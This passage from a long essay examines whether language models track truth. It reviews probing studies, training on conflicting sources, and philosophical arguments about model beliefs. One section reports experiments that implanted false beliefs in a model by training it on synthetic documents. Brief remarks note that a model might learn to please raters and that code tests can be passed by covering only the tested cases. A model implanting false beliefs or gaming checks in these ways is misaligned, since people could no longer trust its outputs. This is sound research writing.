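Both accounts assume that probes can find truth in a model's activations, and try to explain why. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this assumption with negated statements. They used a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell to train probes on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. The training data were labelled statements about several subjects, such as animals and inventions, and the test statements were about a subject left out of training. They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the model's last layer.

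| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Companies | 72% | 56% | 57% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject. Even then, the best accuracy in any of the three layers tested was 63%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy would be about 17%. The probes did better than that, but they were not detecting whether the whole sentence was true.

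Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, so that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and one of them is close to 0. A probe that detects truth would meet both conditions, but so would one that detects the absence of the word "not". On the last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to those with one, regardless of whether they were true. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

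A better probe might handle negation, and other models may represent truth more cleanly than the one early model where probing failed. But later work on more models has also found problems. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 openly available models on about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. About 6,250 of these used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," so a model had no basis for classing them as true or false. Common probing methods didn't find a direction for truth that worked reliably on new data, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

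Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a new kind of probe that can also answer "neither". They found that the models encode a third signal, distinct from both true and false, and that falsehood is not just the opposite of truth. This makes sense given how the small network works. It recognises a false statement by comparing it with a memorised attribute, and it has no memorised attribute for an invented city. The idealised documents contained no unknown subjects, so the small network never had to represent this case.

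If models judge statements partly by their context, a probe's output should change with the context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with school science questions. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, and the context may state that New York is in the northern hemisphere. When helpful context was added, the average probability given by one of the paper's probes for Llama2-7b rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for correct answers and fell from 0.50 to 0.24 for incorrect ones.

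Irrelevant context influenced this probe about as much as relevant context did. An unrelated statement typically moved the probe's output 0.90 times as far as the relevant one, and a string of random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. Training the probe on examples with context reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.52, which are still large for text that has no bearing on the answer.

They also changed the activations for the statements in the context to make them look less true. In Llama2-13b, this lowered the probability of the answers those statements supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of the answers they contradicted. So the model seems to use whatever these probes detect when it works out what one statement implies about another.

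Some researchers have hoped to use probes to catch a model saying something false when its activations encode the truth. Probes are sometimes more accurate than a model's own answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reports that this is often because the probes are better calibrated when the model is uncertain, rather than because they find correct answers that the model was confident about but didn't give.

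Even a probe that passed all of these tests might be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers need statements with undisputed labels to train and test a probe, and that the true ones are usually also widely believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on these statements, and so would a probe for the most frequent attribute in the training text, which is all that the small network represents. Researchers would need statements that most writers get wrong to tell these probes apart.

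## What do models learn when their sources contradict each other?

When most writers are wrong, the most frequent answer can still be right if they make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same one. Suppose 40% of the texts that date a certain battle give the correct year, and the other 60% divide evenly among twelve wrong years, so that each wrong year appears in 5% of the texts. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct year a probability of 0.40, eight times as much as any other, so a program that always picks the model's most probable answer gets the year right.

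However, the model's probabilities don't favor the truth. The wrong years have a total probability of 0.60, exactly their share of the texts, so an answer sampled from these probabilities is wrong 60% of the time. The correct year is the most probable answer only because the errors are split among several wrong years.

Typing mistakes and slips of memory probably scatter like this, while misconceptions such as the one about Sydney don't. A test of whether training favours correct answers more than their frequency alone would explain has to account for this scattering.

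### Correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026) proposes such a test in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint on small models and mostly synthetic mathematics. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on text containing one correct and one wrong solution to each of 5,000 problems. A program wrote both solutions in the same step-by-step format. One problem was to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, and the correct answer is 2*x* + 15.

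In some training sets the errors are random. The program changes a step arbitrarily and might arrive at 2*x* + 11. In others the errors are coherent, meaning they follow one false rule on every problem of the same type. If the rule is *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, the answer here is 2*x* + 5.

Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This is fair if the text contains only one wrong version, as in *Layer of Truth* (2025), which defines a model's belief as its preference between a true continuation and a single false one. If there are many wrong versions, the test can show a strong preference for the correct answer even when the network has only matched the frequencies in the text. Suppose a network has learned which twelve errors the program can make on a problem, but not which one it made. The network gives the correct solution a probability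 of 0.5 and each error about 0.042. When the correct solution is compared with any one error, it gets 92% of their combined probability.

Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program could have made:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

If the network has no preference, the share is 50%, no matter how many errors are possible. The table compares this share with two pairwise measures. The first is the same share calculated with only the error that appeared in the text. The second is how often the network gives the correct solution a higher average probability per token than that error.

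| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: against one error | Random errors: comparisons won | Coherent errors: share | Coherent errors: share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

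With random errors, the largest of these networks favours correct solutions, but only by 9 percentage points. The pairwise measures exaggerate this margin by a factor of three to four. Krestnikov found almost the same share, 59.4%, on a second set of problems made by a different program.

Small networks give some probability to solutions that never occurred in their training text, and the sum over all possible errors includes that probability, so their low shares don't mean that they prefer errors. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training networks on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so a small network could slightly prefer correct solutions without the measure showing it. On the second set of problems, the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

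The networks did not filter out coherent errors at any size. The apparent slight preference for the false rule, with shares of 43.5% to 48.8%, may reflect length, since the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were closer to 50%.

Log loss doesn't reward even the 86-million-parameter model's preference for correct solutions. Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's share of correct solutions is exactly 50%. A share of 59% adds about 0.016 nats per solution if we treat the choice between correct and wrong as a yes-or-no forecast. The preference must therefore come from how the network learns, and a network that fitted its training text perfectly would not have it.

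### When errors outnumber correct solutions

Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter networks on text with several random errors for each correct solution.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones four to one, the correct solution had nearly twice the share that its frequency would give it. Part of the difference comes from solution length, since the share in the last row was 31.4% among solutions of equal length. Each figure also rests on only two training runs. Errors still received most of the probability in the last two rows, so an answer sampled from these networks would usually be wrong.

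Models are much more likely to prefer a coherent error that outnumbers the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest network preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The pairwise measure is fair here because the false rule allows only one wrong solution per problem. These results agree with those of TruthfulQA, in which models repeated common misconceptions.

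### Errors that a network can predict

Krestnikov's first hypothesis was compression. A network can store the rules of algebra once and use them on every problem, but it has to memorise each random error separately. A coherent false rule is as easy to store as a true one, so it should do equally well. If so, more complicated false systems should lose more probability to the truth.

Two experiments seemed to confirm this at first. In one, Krestnikov raised the number of false rules for each type of problem from one to two, and the program picked between them at random. The correct solution then won 79% of comparisons, up from 47%. But its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. It won more often because the network split the remaining probability between two errors.

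In the other experiment, a single false rule added a number to a product, taking the number from a table of 1 to 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's pairwise score against the one error in the text rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table got longer, but its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A network that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the entries, which raises the pairwise score even if the network has no preference for the truth.

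Krestnikov has since withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper: that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system, that networks favour coherent errors over correct solutions, and that the preference for correct solutions over random errors exists at every size. The apparent preference for coherent errors was an effect of length.

To test whether it matters if a network can predict which error will appear, Krestnikov also changed how the program chose the errors in the training text and then tested the networks on new problems. The share always included the same list of about 17 possible errors per problem, except in the version with one false rule. The results for networks with 474 million parameters were as follows.

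| How the program chose the error | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation that the networks never learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers in the problem | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By one false rule for all problems of a type | 49.9% |
| No errors in the text | 97.2% |

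The errors in the second row follow a fixed rule, like those in the fifth, but the networks never learned that rule, and the correct solution did as well against them as against random errors. When the networks could predict the error from one digit, the correct solution's share fell below 50%. This difference between random errors and errors predictable from one digit held in networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

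The 43.4% is harder to interpret. The network may have moved probability towards the false system, or just become less sure of the correct solution. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities, which can't distinguish the two. Against the error that the digit selected, the correct solution still had 65.1%. The training sets for the random and the one-digit errors also contained different problems, so one network may have learned more arithmetic than the other. An error that is easier to predict is also easier to store, so compression could still be part of the explanation.

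There is one exception to the finding that coherent errors compete about equally with correct answers. When the table in the earlier experiment had a single entry, the false rule added the same number to the first product in every problem and left the later steps correct. The rule was consistent and gave each problem one false solution, of the same length as the correct one, yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this that is backed by measurements.

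Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose. The program replaced names in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. When the program replaced each name with a random one instead, there were far too many possible false paragraphs to add up, so that version of the test could not measure a preference. Krestnikov makes no claims about large commercial models.

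### Frequency, style and reputation

The correct and wrong solutions in these experiments looked alike, and in most of the experiments they were equally common. Real sources differ in appearance and frequency, and models respond to both differences.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered a factual question correctly more often when more of their pretraining documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. The paper presents evidence that this relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions that few documents cover. A correct statement in one specialised journal may therefore have little effect on a model, even if no other text contradicts it.

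Models also learn more easily from some styles than others. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that LLaMA2 learned facts faster from text in the style of scientific reports or newspapers. When sources conflicted, it favoured the formal ones and gave less weight to texts with poor spelling. The training style mattered even when the researchers worded the test statements like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the test. In ordinary text this preference probably helps accuracy, because careful writers tend to check their facts as well as their spelling, but it would favour false claims in well-edited text just as much.

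In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on made-up names for famous people. One text might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while separate questions and answers treated xyz as a queen. Every definition began with one of two random strings, representing a source whose definitions always agreed with the answers and one whose definitions never did.

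In a second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new names. A third of the definitions came from the reliable source, a third from the unreliable one, and a third from a new source, marked by a string that had not appeared in training before. The model learned to predict all three kinds of definition equally well. But when the team asked about the new names, it used the definitions from the reliable source slightly more than those from the unreliable one. The second stage did not reward this, since it contained no questions. One explanation the team considers is that the first stage moved the model's parameters to a point where learning a definition from the reliable source also improves its answers to related questions.

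The model learned to favor sources that agreed with the rest of its training text, which may be the closest thing in these experiments to a preference for truth. But if the answers in the first stage had been false, the model would have given the same weight to a source that repeated those falsehoods. It also favored the reliable source too strongly. In a version where that source was wrong 5% of the time, the model took up its wrong definitions more than the other source's correct ones.

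The effect was small and the data were artificial. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no settled explanation for the effect. They also can't explain why, when asked directly who a new name stood for, the model did even better on definitions from the new source.

Another test gives models conflicting information in a prompt, after training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 models preferred information from invented governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

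### Training on invented facts

The strongest test of whether training resists a falsehood is to teach the falsehood to a large model that already has the correct information. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. For each of 24 false claims, another model wrote 40,000 documents that assumed the claim was true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and continued training Llama on the mixture, using a loss like the one used in pretraining.

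One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. After training, the model used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it took the higher temperature into account when answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries. It typically kept to such claims when a second model argued against them for four turns, and when the team told it that it had been trained on false information and should answer from common sense. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference. When asked about cakes, Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

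Such training worked poorly for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model trained on this claim used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer was a good predictor of how well the training worked.

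Probes gave similar results. Those trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the invented facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained probes specifically to tell invented facts from real ones. These succeeded for most claims but failed for the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

The reputation of the sources hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional, or missing, and the model learned the false claims about equally well each time. This is compatible with the result of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because the documents about cakes all agreed with one another and the model had no rival sources to choose between. How well the model learned a claim depended more on whether the documents stated it directly and didn't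 contradict one another.

In one version, each document began with a warning that it was synthetic and that someone had put it into the training data to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the model's acceptance of the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could recognise the warning when the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

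The log loss may explain this. After the warning, the document still gives the temperature as 450°F, so the model lowers its loss by predicting that. It can do so by changing its general information about cakes or by learning a special case for documents with warnings, and both predict these documents equally well. The general change would raise the loss only on other text about baking that gives the right temperature without a warning, and a random selection of web pages probably contains little of it.

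In another version of the experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. Without the instruction, the model went back to the correct answer. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but didn't change its ordinary answers.

These experiments don't reproduce ordinary pretraining, because the model had already been through pretraining and chat training, and Slocum and colleagues chose the documents it saw next. In real text, a false claim competes with correct statements of the same fact. The documents still changed the model's answers, though it had presumably learned the right baking temperature from many earlier sources.

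A model may also repeat a false claim without using it much. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. Asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. The documents used by Slocum and colleagues may have had a wider influence because they were so varied. When that team used the same number of less varied documents, the model still answered direct questions with the false claim but applied it less elsewhere.

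Models hold a false claim less firmly when it is put in the prompt than when they are trained on it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept whatever false facts a prompt contained. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but when faced with repeated objections, the models abandoned the false facts more easily than models trained on documents about one false fact.

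### What makes a falsehood last

The invented claims about cakes and gravity were equally consistent within their own documents, but they differed in how much other text they conflicted with. A false baking temperature conflicts mainly with recipes, while an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with almost everything written about orbits. Under that law, the time for a circular orbit would grow with the square of its radius, so if Earth's year stayed the same, Mars would take about 2.3 years to orbit the sun instead of 1.9. A network that learned the law would have to predict the figures for Mars and every other planet badly, or store them as exceptions.

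Krestnikov found some direct evidence that such conflicts matter. When the training text tied coherent errors to checks in other areas of mathematics, the correct solution won 71% of comparisons in the smallest network, up from 47%, and 61% in the largest, up from 51%. But Krestnikov didn't measure the share in this experiment, so some of the increase could again come from networks dividing their probability among several errors.

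Next-token training tends to remove two kinds of falsehood from a model's most probable answers: errors that differ from one writer to the next, and claims that make much other text harder to predict. It tends to keep a falsehood that many sources repeat in the same form, or that follows a rule a network can learn, as long as little other text depends on the truth. A coordinated hoax or a popular myth about a historical figure can easily meet these conditions. Errors that are rarely the most probable answer still keep some probability, because people do make them and a model that ruled them out would predict people's writing less well.

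## Does training for prediction make truth the standard a model's states must meet?

A model that has learned a popular myth about a historical figure may predict text about him better than one that has learned only the facts. Learning the myth is a success if the model's internal states are only supposed to help predict text, but a failure if they are supposed to be true, however much it lowers the loss.

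*Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, argues that pretraining sets only the first of these standards, which would mean that purely pretrained models have no beliefs.

### Belief, imagining and capturing text

Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world, but they deny that this makes them beliefs. Someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant, and there is nothing wrong with imagining it just because it's false. If she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Their argument has four steps:

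1. A belief is defective if it is false, and for that reason alone.
2. Pretraining adjusts a model until its probabilities match how text continues. Its internal states are supposed to contribute to this match and to nothing else.
3. A state that contributes well does its job even if it represents the world falsely. A state that contributes badly is defective even if it represents the world correctly.
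4. So no state of a purely pretrained model is defective just because it is false, and none of them is a belief.

They apply this to world models too, since a false but simpler one might capture the text more efficiently. Suppose a small network represents all forty shops in a town as closed on Sundays, when one is open. Few texts mention that shop, so the network predicts text better by using its limited parameters elsewhere. By this argument, nothing is wrong with the network's simpler model of the town, whereas a resident who thought all the shops were closed would have a false belief even if she never went shopping on Sundays.

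Hofweber and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about consistency. The training text contradicts itself, so they see no reason to require consistency of a model meant to capture that text. They contrast this with people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions. This contrast seems overstated. It's consistent that a blogger gave "Sydney" as Australia's capital and an encyclopedia gave "Canberra", and a model could represent both facts without contradicting itself.

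### Three ways to acquire the standard

The argument covers only models that have had no training beyond ordinary text prediction. Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which truth could become the standard for a model's states:

- Developers can train the model further on human feedback. If the raters reward truthful answers, training selects states partly because they help to produce such answers.
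- Developers can connect the model to a camera, so that what is in front of it affects its states. This assumes that perception is generally accurate, or at least has the function of being accurate.
- Developers can pretrain the model on text that they chose because it is true. It isn't enough if the text merely happens to be true.

The third exception has the odd consequence that whether a model could have beliefs can depend on why its training data was chosen. Suppose one team collects a set of textbooks because they are accurate, and another collects the same textbooks because they are out of copyright. If both teams train identical networks in the same way, they get the same parameters, but only the first team's model could have beliefs. This may be acceptable, because identical objects can differ in purpose. A stone that a mason cut as a doorstop is for holding doors open, even if an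 identical stone on a beach has no purpose.

A more serious problem is that this exception lets developers' purposes determine what a model's states ought to do, while the second step of the argument considers only what pretraining optimises. Developers rarely want a next-token predictor for its own sake. Olmo 3's developers added mathematics and code to the later stages of its training, presumably because they wanted a model that gets both right. Many base models may therefore already meet the third exception in part, if purposes count. If only the optimisation counts, choosing true text shouldn't matter, because the loss function is the same whether or not the text is true.

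### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann defend the possibility that language models have beliefs against the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who claimed that the mechanisms of a bare language model "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts. They reply with the example of an investor who cares only about her returns. We wouldn't conclude that she has no beliefs about the firms she invests in, since she probably needs such beliefs to make a profit. A model might likewise need to tell truth from falsehood to predict text.

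Goldstein and Levinstein (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026) accept that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. They argue that pretraining could still favour such representation as a means to better prediction, because some understanding of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. They also think the sceptics' argument would count against human thinking, which involves a lot of pattern recognition and statistical learning as well. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about means and ends through a comparison with evolution. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce.

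None of these philosophers claims that accuracy always helps. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which misperceiving the payoffs of dealing with others is an advantage. In some other models, learning from the environment before acting isn't worthwhile, so selection doesn't favour having beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

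Hofweber and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They also expect a true world model to help a network learn its data, so both sides treat accuracy in a pretrained model as instrumental. They disagree about what else a belief requires. Herrmann and Levinstein look for states that track the truth and guide what the model does, while Hofweber and colleagues also require that such a state be defective whenever it is false.

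The investor's beliefs meet that further requirement. If she wrongly thinks that a firm has found oil, and its shares rise for another reason, she makes money but her belief is still mistaken. So a state can have truth as its standard while also serving another purpose. But the investor was capable of belief before she bought any shares, so the example doesn't explain how a model's states could acquire this standard.

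### What a heart is for

Some philosophers explain such standards by selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Natural selection favored hearts because they pumped, so on this view pumping is the heart's function and the sound is a side effect. Selection favored pumping only because it helped animals reproduce, but the heart's function is still to pump, so a heart that pumps weakly is defective even if its owner has many children.

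Teleosemantics applies this idea to representation. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies, and according to the philosopher Karen Neander, this is why the states represent such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network is similar enough to natural selection, since it retains parameter configurations that reduce the loss. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and the adjustments in training are not.

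If training kept a state because it was accurate, then by the same reasoning the state is for being accurate, and it fails when it is false. Hofweber and colleagues can't reject this just because accuracy is only a means in pretraining, since it is also only a means in their first exception, training on human feedback. That training is based on scores for a model's answers rather than its internal states, so it favours accurate states only because they help to produce truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues would have to object that the end in pretraining is predicting text. But hearts are for pumping, even though natural selection favoured them because pumping helped animals reproduce.

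This reply covers only states that training kept because they were accurate. A toad that snaps at a rolling pebble gets nothing to eat, so such mistakes don't help explain why toads have these states. But a model lowers its loss when it expects casual web pages to name Sydney as Australia's capital. If training kept a state because it matches a common misconception like this one, then matching the misconception is the state's function.

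In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière applied a similar test to whether a model's states refer to anything outside language. To refer, a state must carry information about something in the world and have the right history of learning or selection. They thought next-token prediction by itself sets a standard only within language, and found further training on human feedback more promising. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also found it hard to identify a function in pretraining that involves the world.

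In a later post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best example is a board-game model such as Othello-GPT, in which a state that tracks the board helps predict the next legal move.

A state can have the function of being accurate and still be wrong much of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives the example of prey animals, which may often represent a predator that isn't there. A high error rate therefore doesn't rule out truth as the standard.

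### What did training keep the state for?

Finding an accurate state in a model doesn't show why it is there. A doctor can learn a lot about a heart from its sound, although hearts didn't evolve to make it. Similarly, a probe might detect something that accompanies truth but didn't help lower the loss.

Editing the activations, as with Othello-GPT, can show that the network uses the state. But on these theories, a function depends on history, so researchers would also have to show that the state's accuracy lowered the loss during training. They could save a network at many points in training, scramble the state at each point and measure how much the loss rises. They could also train a second network on text where accuracy doesn't help and see whether the state still develops. In an example of this second test, the small transformers never learned to tell true from false when every document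 was truthful.

Accuracy about the world is harder to distinguish from accuracy about what writers think. Suppose the newspaper reporter sometimes gets the state of the bridge wrong, with the same figures as before, but always writes what he believes. The table compares how well a network could predict his word given different information.

| What the network's state tracks | Expected loss (nats) |
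|---|---|
| Neither the bridge nor the reporter's opinion | 0.669 |
| Whether the bridge is open | 0.249 |
| Whether the reporter thinks it is open | 0 |

The reporter's opinion about the bridge is correct on 93% of days, so a researcher using a probe could easily confuse a state that tracks the opinion with one that tracks the bridge. On the other 7%, predicting from the opinion gives a lower loss. If the network had to predict only this notice, and could work out the reporter's opinion from the rest of the newspaper, keeping a separate state for the bridge would not reduce the loss.

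Suppose the newspaper also prints letters from people who tried to cross that day and the passenger numbers of a nearby ferry. A closed bridge would affect both the letters and the ferry numbers, but the reporter's slip would not. A state that tracks the bridge would then help the network predict many writers who make different mistakes, and training could keep that state because it is right about the bridge. If the letter writers had only read the reporter's notice, they would share his opinion instead, and a state that tracked his opinion would predict their letters better.

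The case for truth as a standard is therefore strongest for facts that many people can check for themselves, and weak for claims that people mostly copy from one another. One could test this by training networks on both kinds of newspaper and comparing their states on days when the reporter is wrong.

### Appearances

Hofweber and colleagues question whether their own exceptions connect a model to the truth, since human raters reward what they believe to be true and a camera connects a model only to how things look. But Hofweber and colleagues point out that the same worry applies to people, whose senses arguably tell them only how the world appears. If such indirect access ruled out truth as a standard, people wouldn't have beliefs either.

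*The Vector Grounding Problem* similarly notes that most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium but can think and talk about it because of other people's testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it would still learn from a record of people's contact with the world.

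The sensorigraph also casts doubt on the exception for cameras. If a network learns only to predict recordings, by Hofweber and colleagues' argument its states are for capturing recordings, just as a language model's are for capturing text. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that a model with image input needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixels.

The parity objection shows that indirect access doesn't rule out truth as a standard, but human senses and language models were shaped differently. Natural selection acted on the consequences of our ancestors' perceptions, such as falling after mistaking a cliff edge for solid ground, rather than on how well they predicted appearances. In pretraining, a model lowers its loss by predicting what a writer wrote, even if the writer was wrong about the cliff.

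The writers do have to deal with real cliffs, and their texts reflect what they have learned. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes such inherited correction from live correction. The concept of fever, for example, developed as people adjusted thermometers, thresholds and estimates of normal body temperature to one another. A model trained on text can inherit the results if they survive the selection of the text and the training. But after training, a new discrepancy can't affect its answers unless something brings in current evidence.

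Whether a state ought to be true is a separate question from whether anything would reveal an error in it. Reynolds illustrates the difference with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which is true under the same conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or a language model. The instrument's logs and reference standards can expose an error. But if a language model writes the sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports, no check could catch the mistake.

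### Rewarding correct answers

Training on human feedback is the clearest of the three exceptions because it can penalise false answers. Raters typically judge answers partly on truthfulness, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that this can give a language model the function of producing factually correct statements.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model's connection to the world derives entirely from the raters'. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that lack language, which natural selection favoured for things like feeding and fleeing, whereas language models are selected for being linguistically adequate. The objection is right about mistakes that all the raters share. If they all think Sydney is the capital of Australia, the feedback will favour "Sydney".

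Feedback training still differs from pretraining. A rater told to reward truthful answers makes a mistake by rewarding "Sydney", but a web page in the training data that says "Sydney" is a correct record of what someone wrote. The feedback procedure therefore has truth as its standard even when the raters get it wrong. Whether the model's states inherit that standard depends on whether the developers' purposes count, or only what the training actually rewarded. Reynolds predicts that feedback based on people's preferences will make answers fit the conversation better before it makes them more responsive to the facts.

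Developers can avoid relying on raters for problems whose answers a program can check. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, though it looks prime. If most writers called it prime, pretraining would favour that answer, and so would feedback from raters who made the same mistake. A program that multiplies the proposed factors would still reward 7 × 13. For code, developers often use tests, a slightly weaker check because a program can pass by handling only the cases they cover.

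Training on checkable answers rewards correct answers directly, but it treats the states that lead to them as means. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which happens to be right, so a program that checks only the final answer would reward it. The method fails for most other fractions, and training on a wide range of them would discourage it. But training wouldn't discourage a false step that gave the right answer to every training problem. If truth can't be the standard for states that serve as means, then training on checkable answers doesn't make it the standard for a model's states either.

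Later training may also affect only some of a model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. But the fine-tuning data may contain no question about the length of an obscure river. In that case, unless fine-tuning selects a general mechanism for recalling facts, the state that represents the river's length was selected only in pretraining. Truth could then be the standard for only some of a chat model's states.

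A prompt might also set a standard without any further training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* discusses an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 the names and numerical codes of a few colours and asked for the codes of others. Success depends on how the colours are related, so the task involves more than predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that even a pretrained model could have such a standard while the prompt lasts. But GPT-3 could also follow examples of directions in a rotated world, where the labels no longer matched ordinary left and right. What counts as correct in such cases seems to depend on the examples in the prompt.

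### A standard without an aim

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, and Hofweber and colleagues describe what a model's states "aim" to achieve. This language needn't imply that the model wants anything. A heart pumps blood without wanting to, and a toad catches flies, which helps it reproduce, without wanting descendants.

A training loss likewise describes how training changes a model's parameters, and the trained model need not try to lower it. Training strengthens whatever computations led to a lower loss or a higher reward. If raters reward truthful answers, training might produce a model that tries to be truthful, one that tries to please raters, or one with a collection of habits and no overall goal. As long as the raters recognise the truth, all three could receive the same reward.

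The investor example can obscure this point because the investor does want her profit. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a language model may be "doing its best to track truths about the world" in order to predict accurately. In a footnote, they set aside inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system's own objective, if it has one, matches the objective it was trained on. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether current AI agents have desires. They note that the agents' objectives come from users' prompts, and that pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions all influence their behaviour without producing a clear hierarchy of goals.

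If a base model wanted a low loss on the text it produces, it could write one word repeatedly, because each repetition would be easy to predict. Pretraining doesn't teach it to do this, since the model never chooses the text on which it is scored. The model could still have a state that represents a bridge as open, and that is mistaken when the bridge is closed, if training kept that state because it was right about the bridge. This wouldn't require the model to want a low loss or care about bridges.

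## Does accuracy trained without a goal show that epistemic reasons do not depend on goals?

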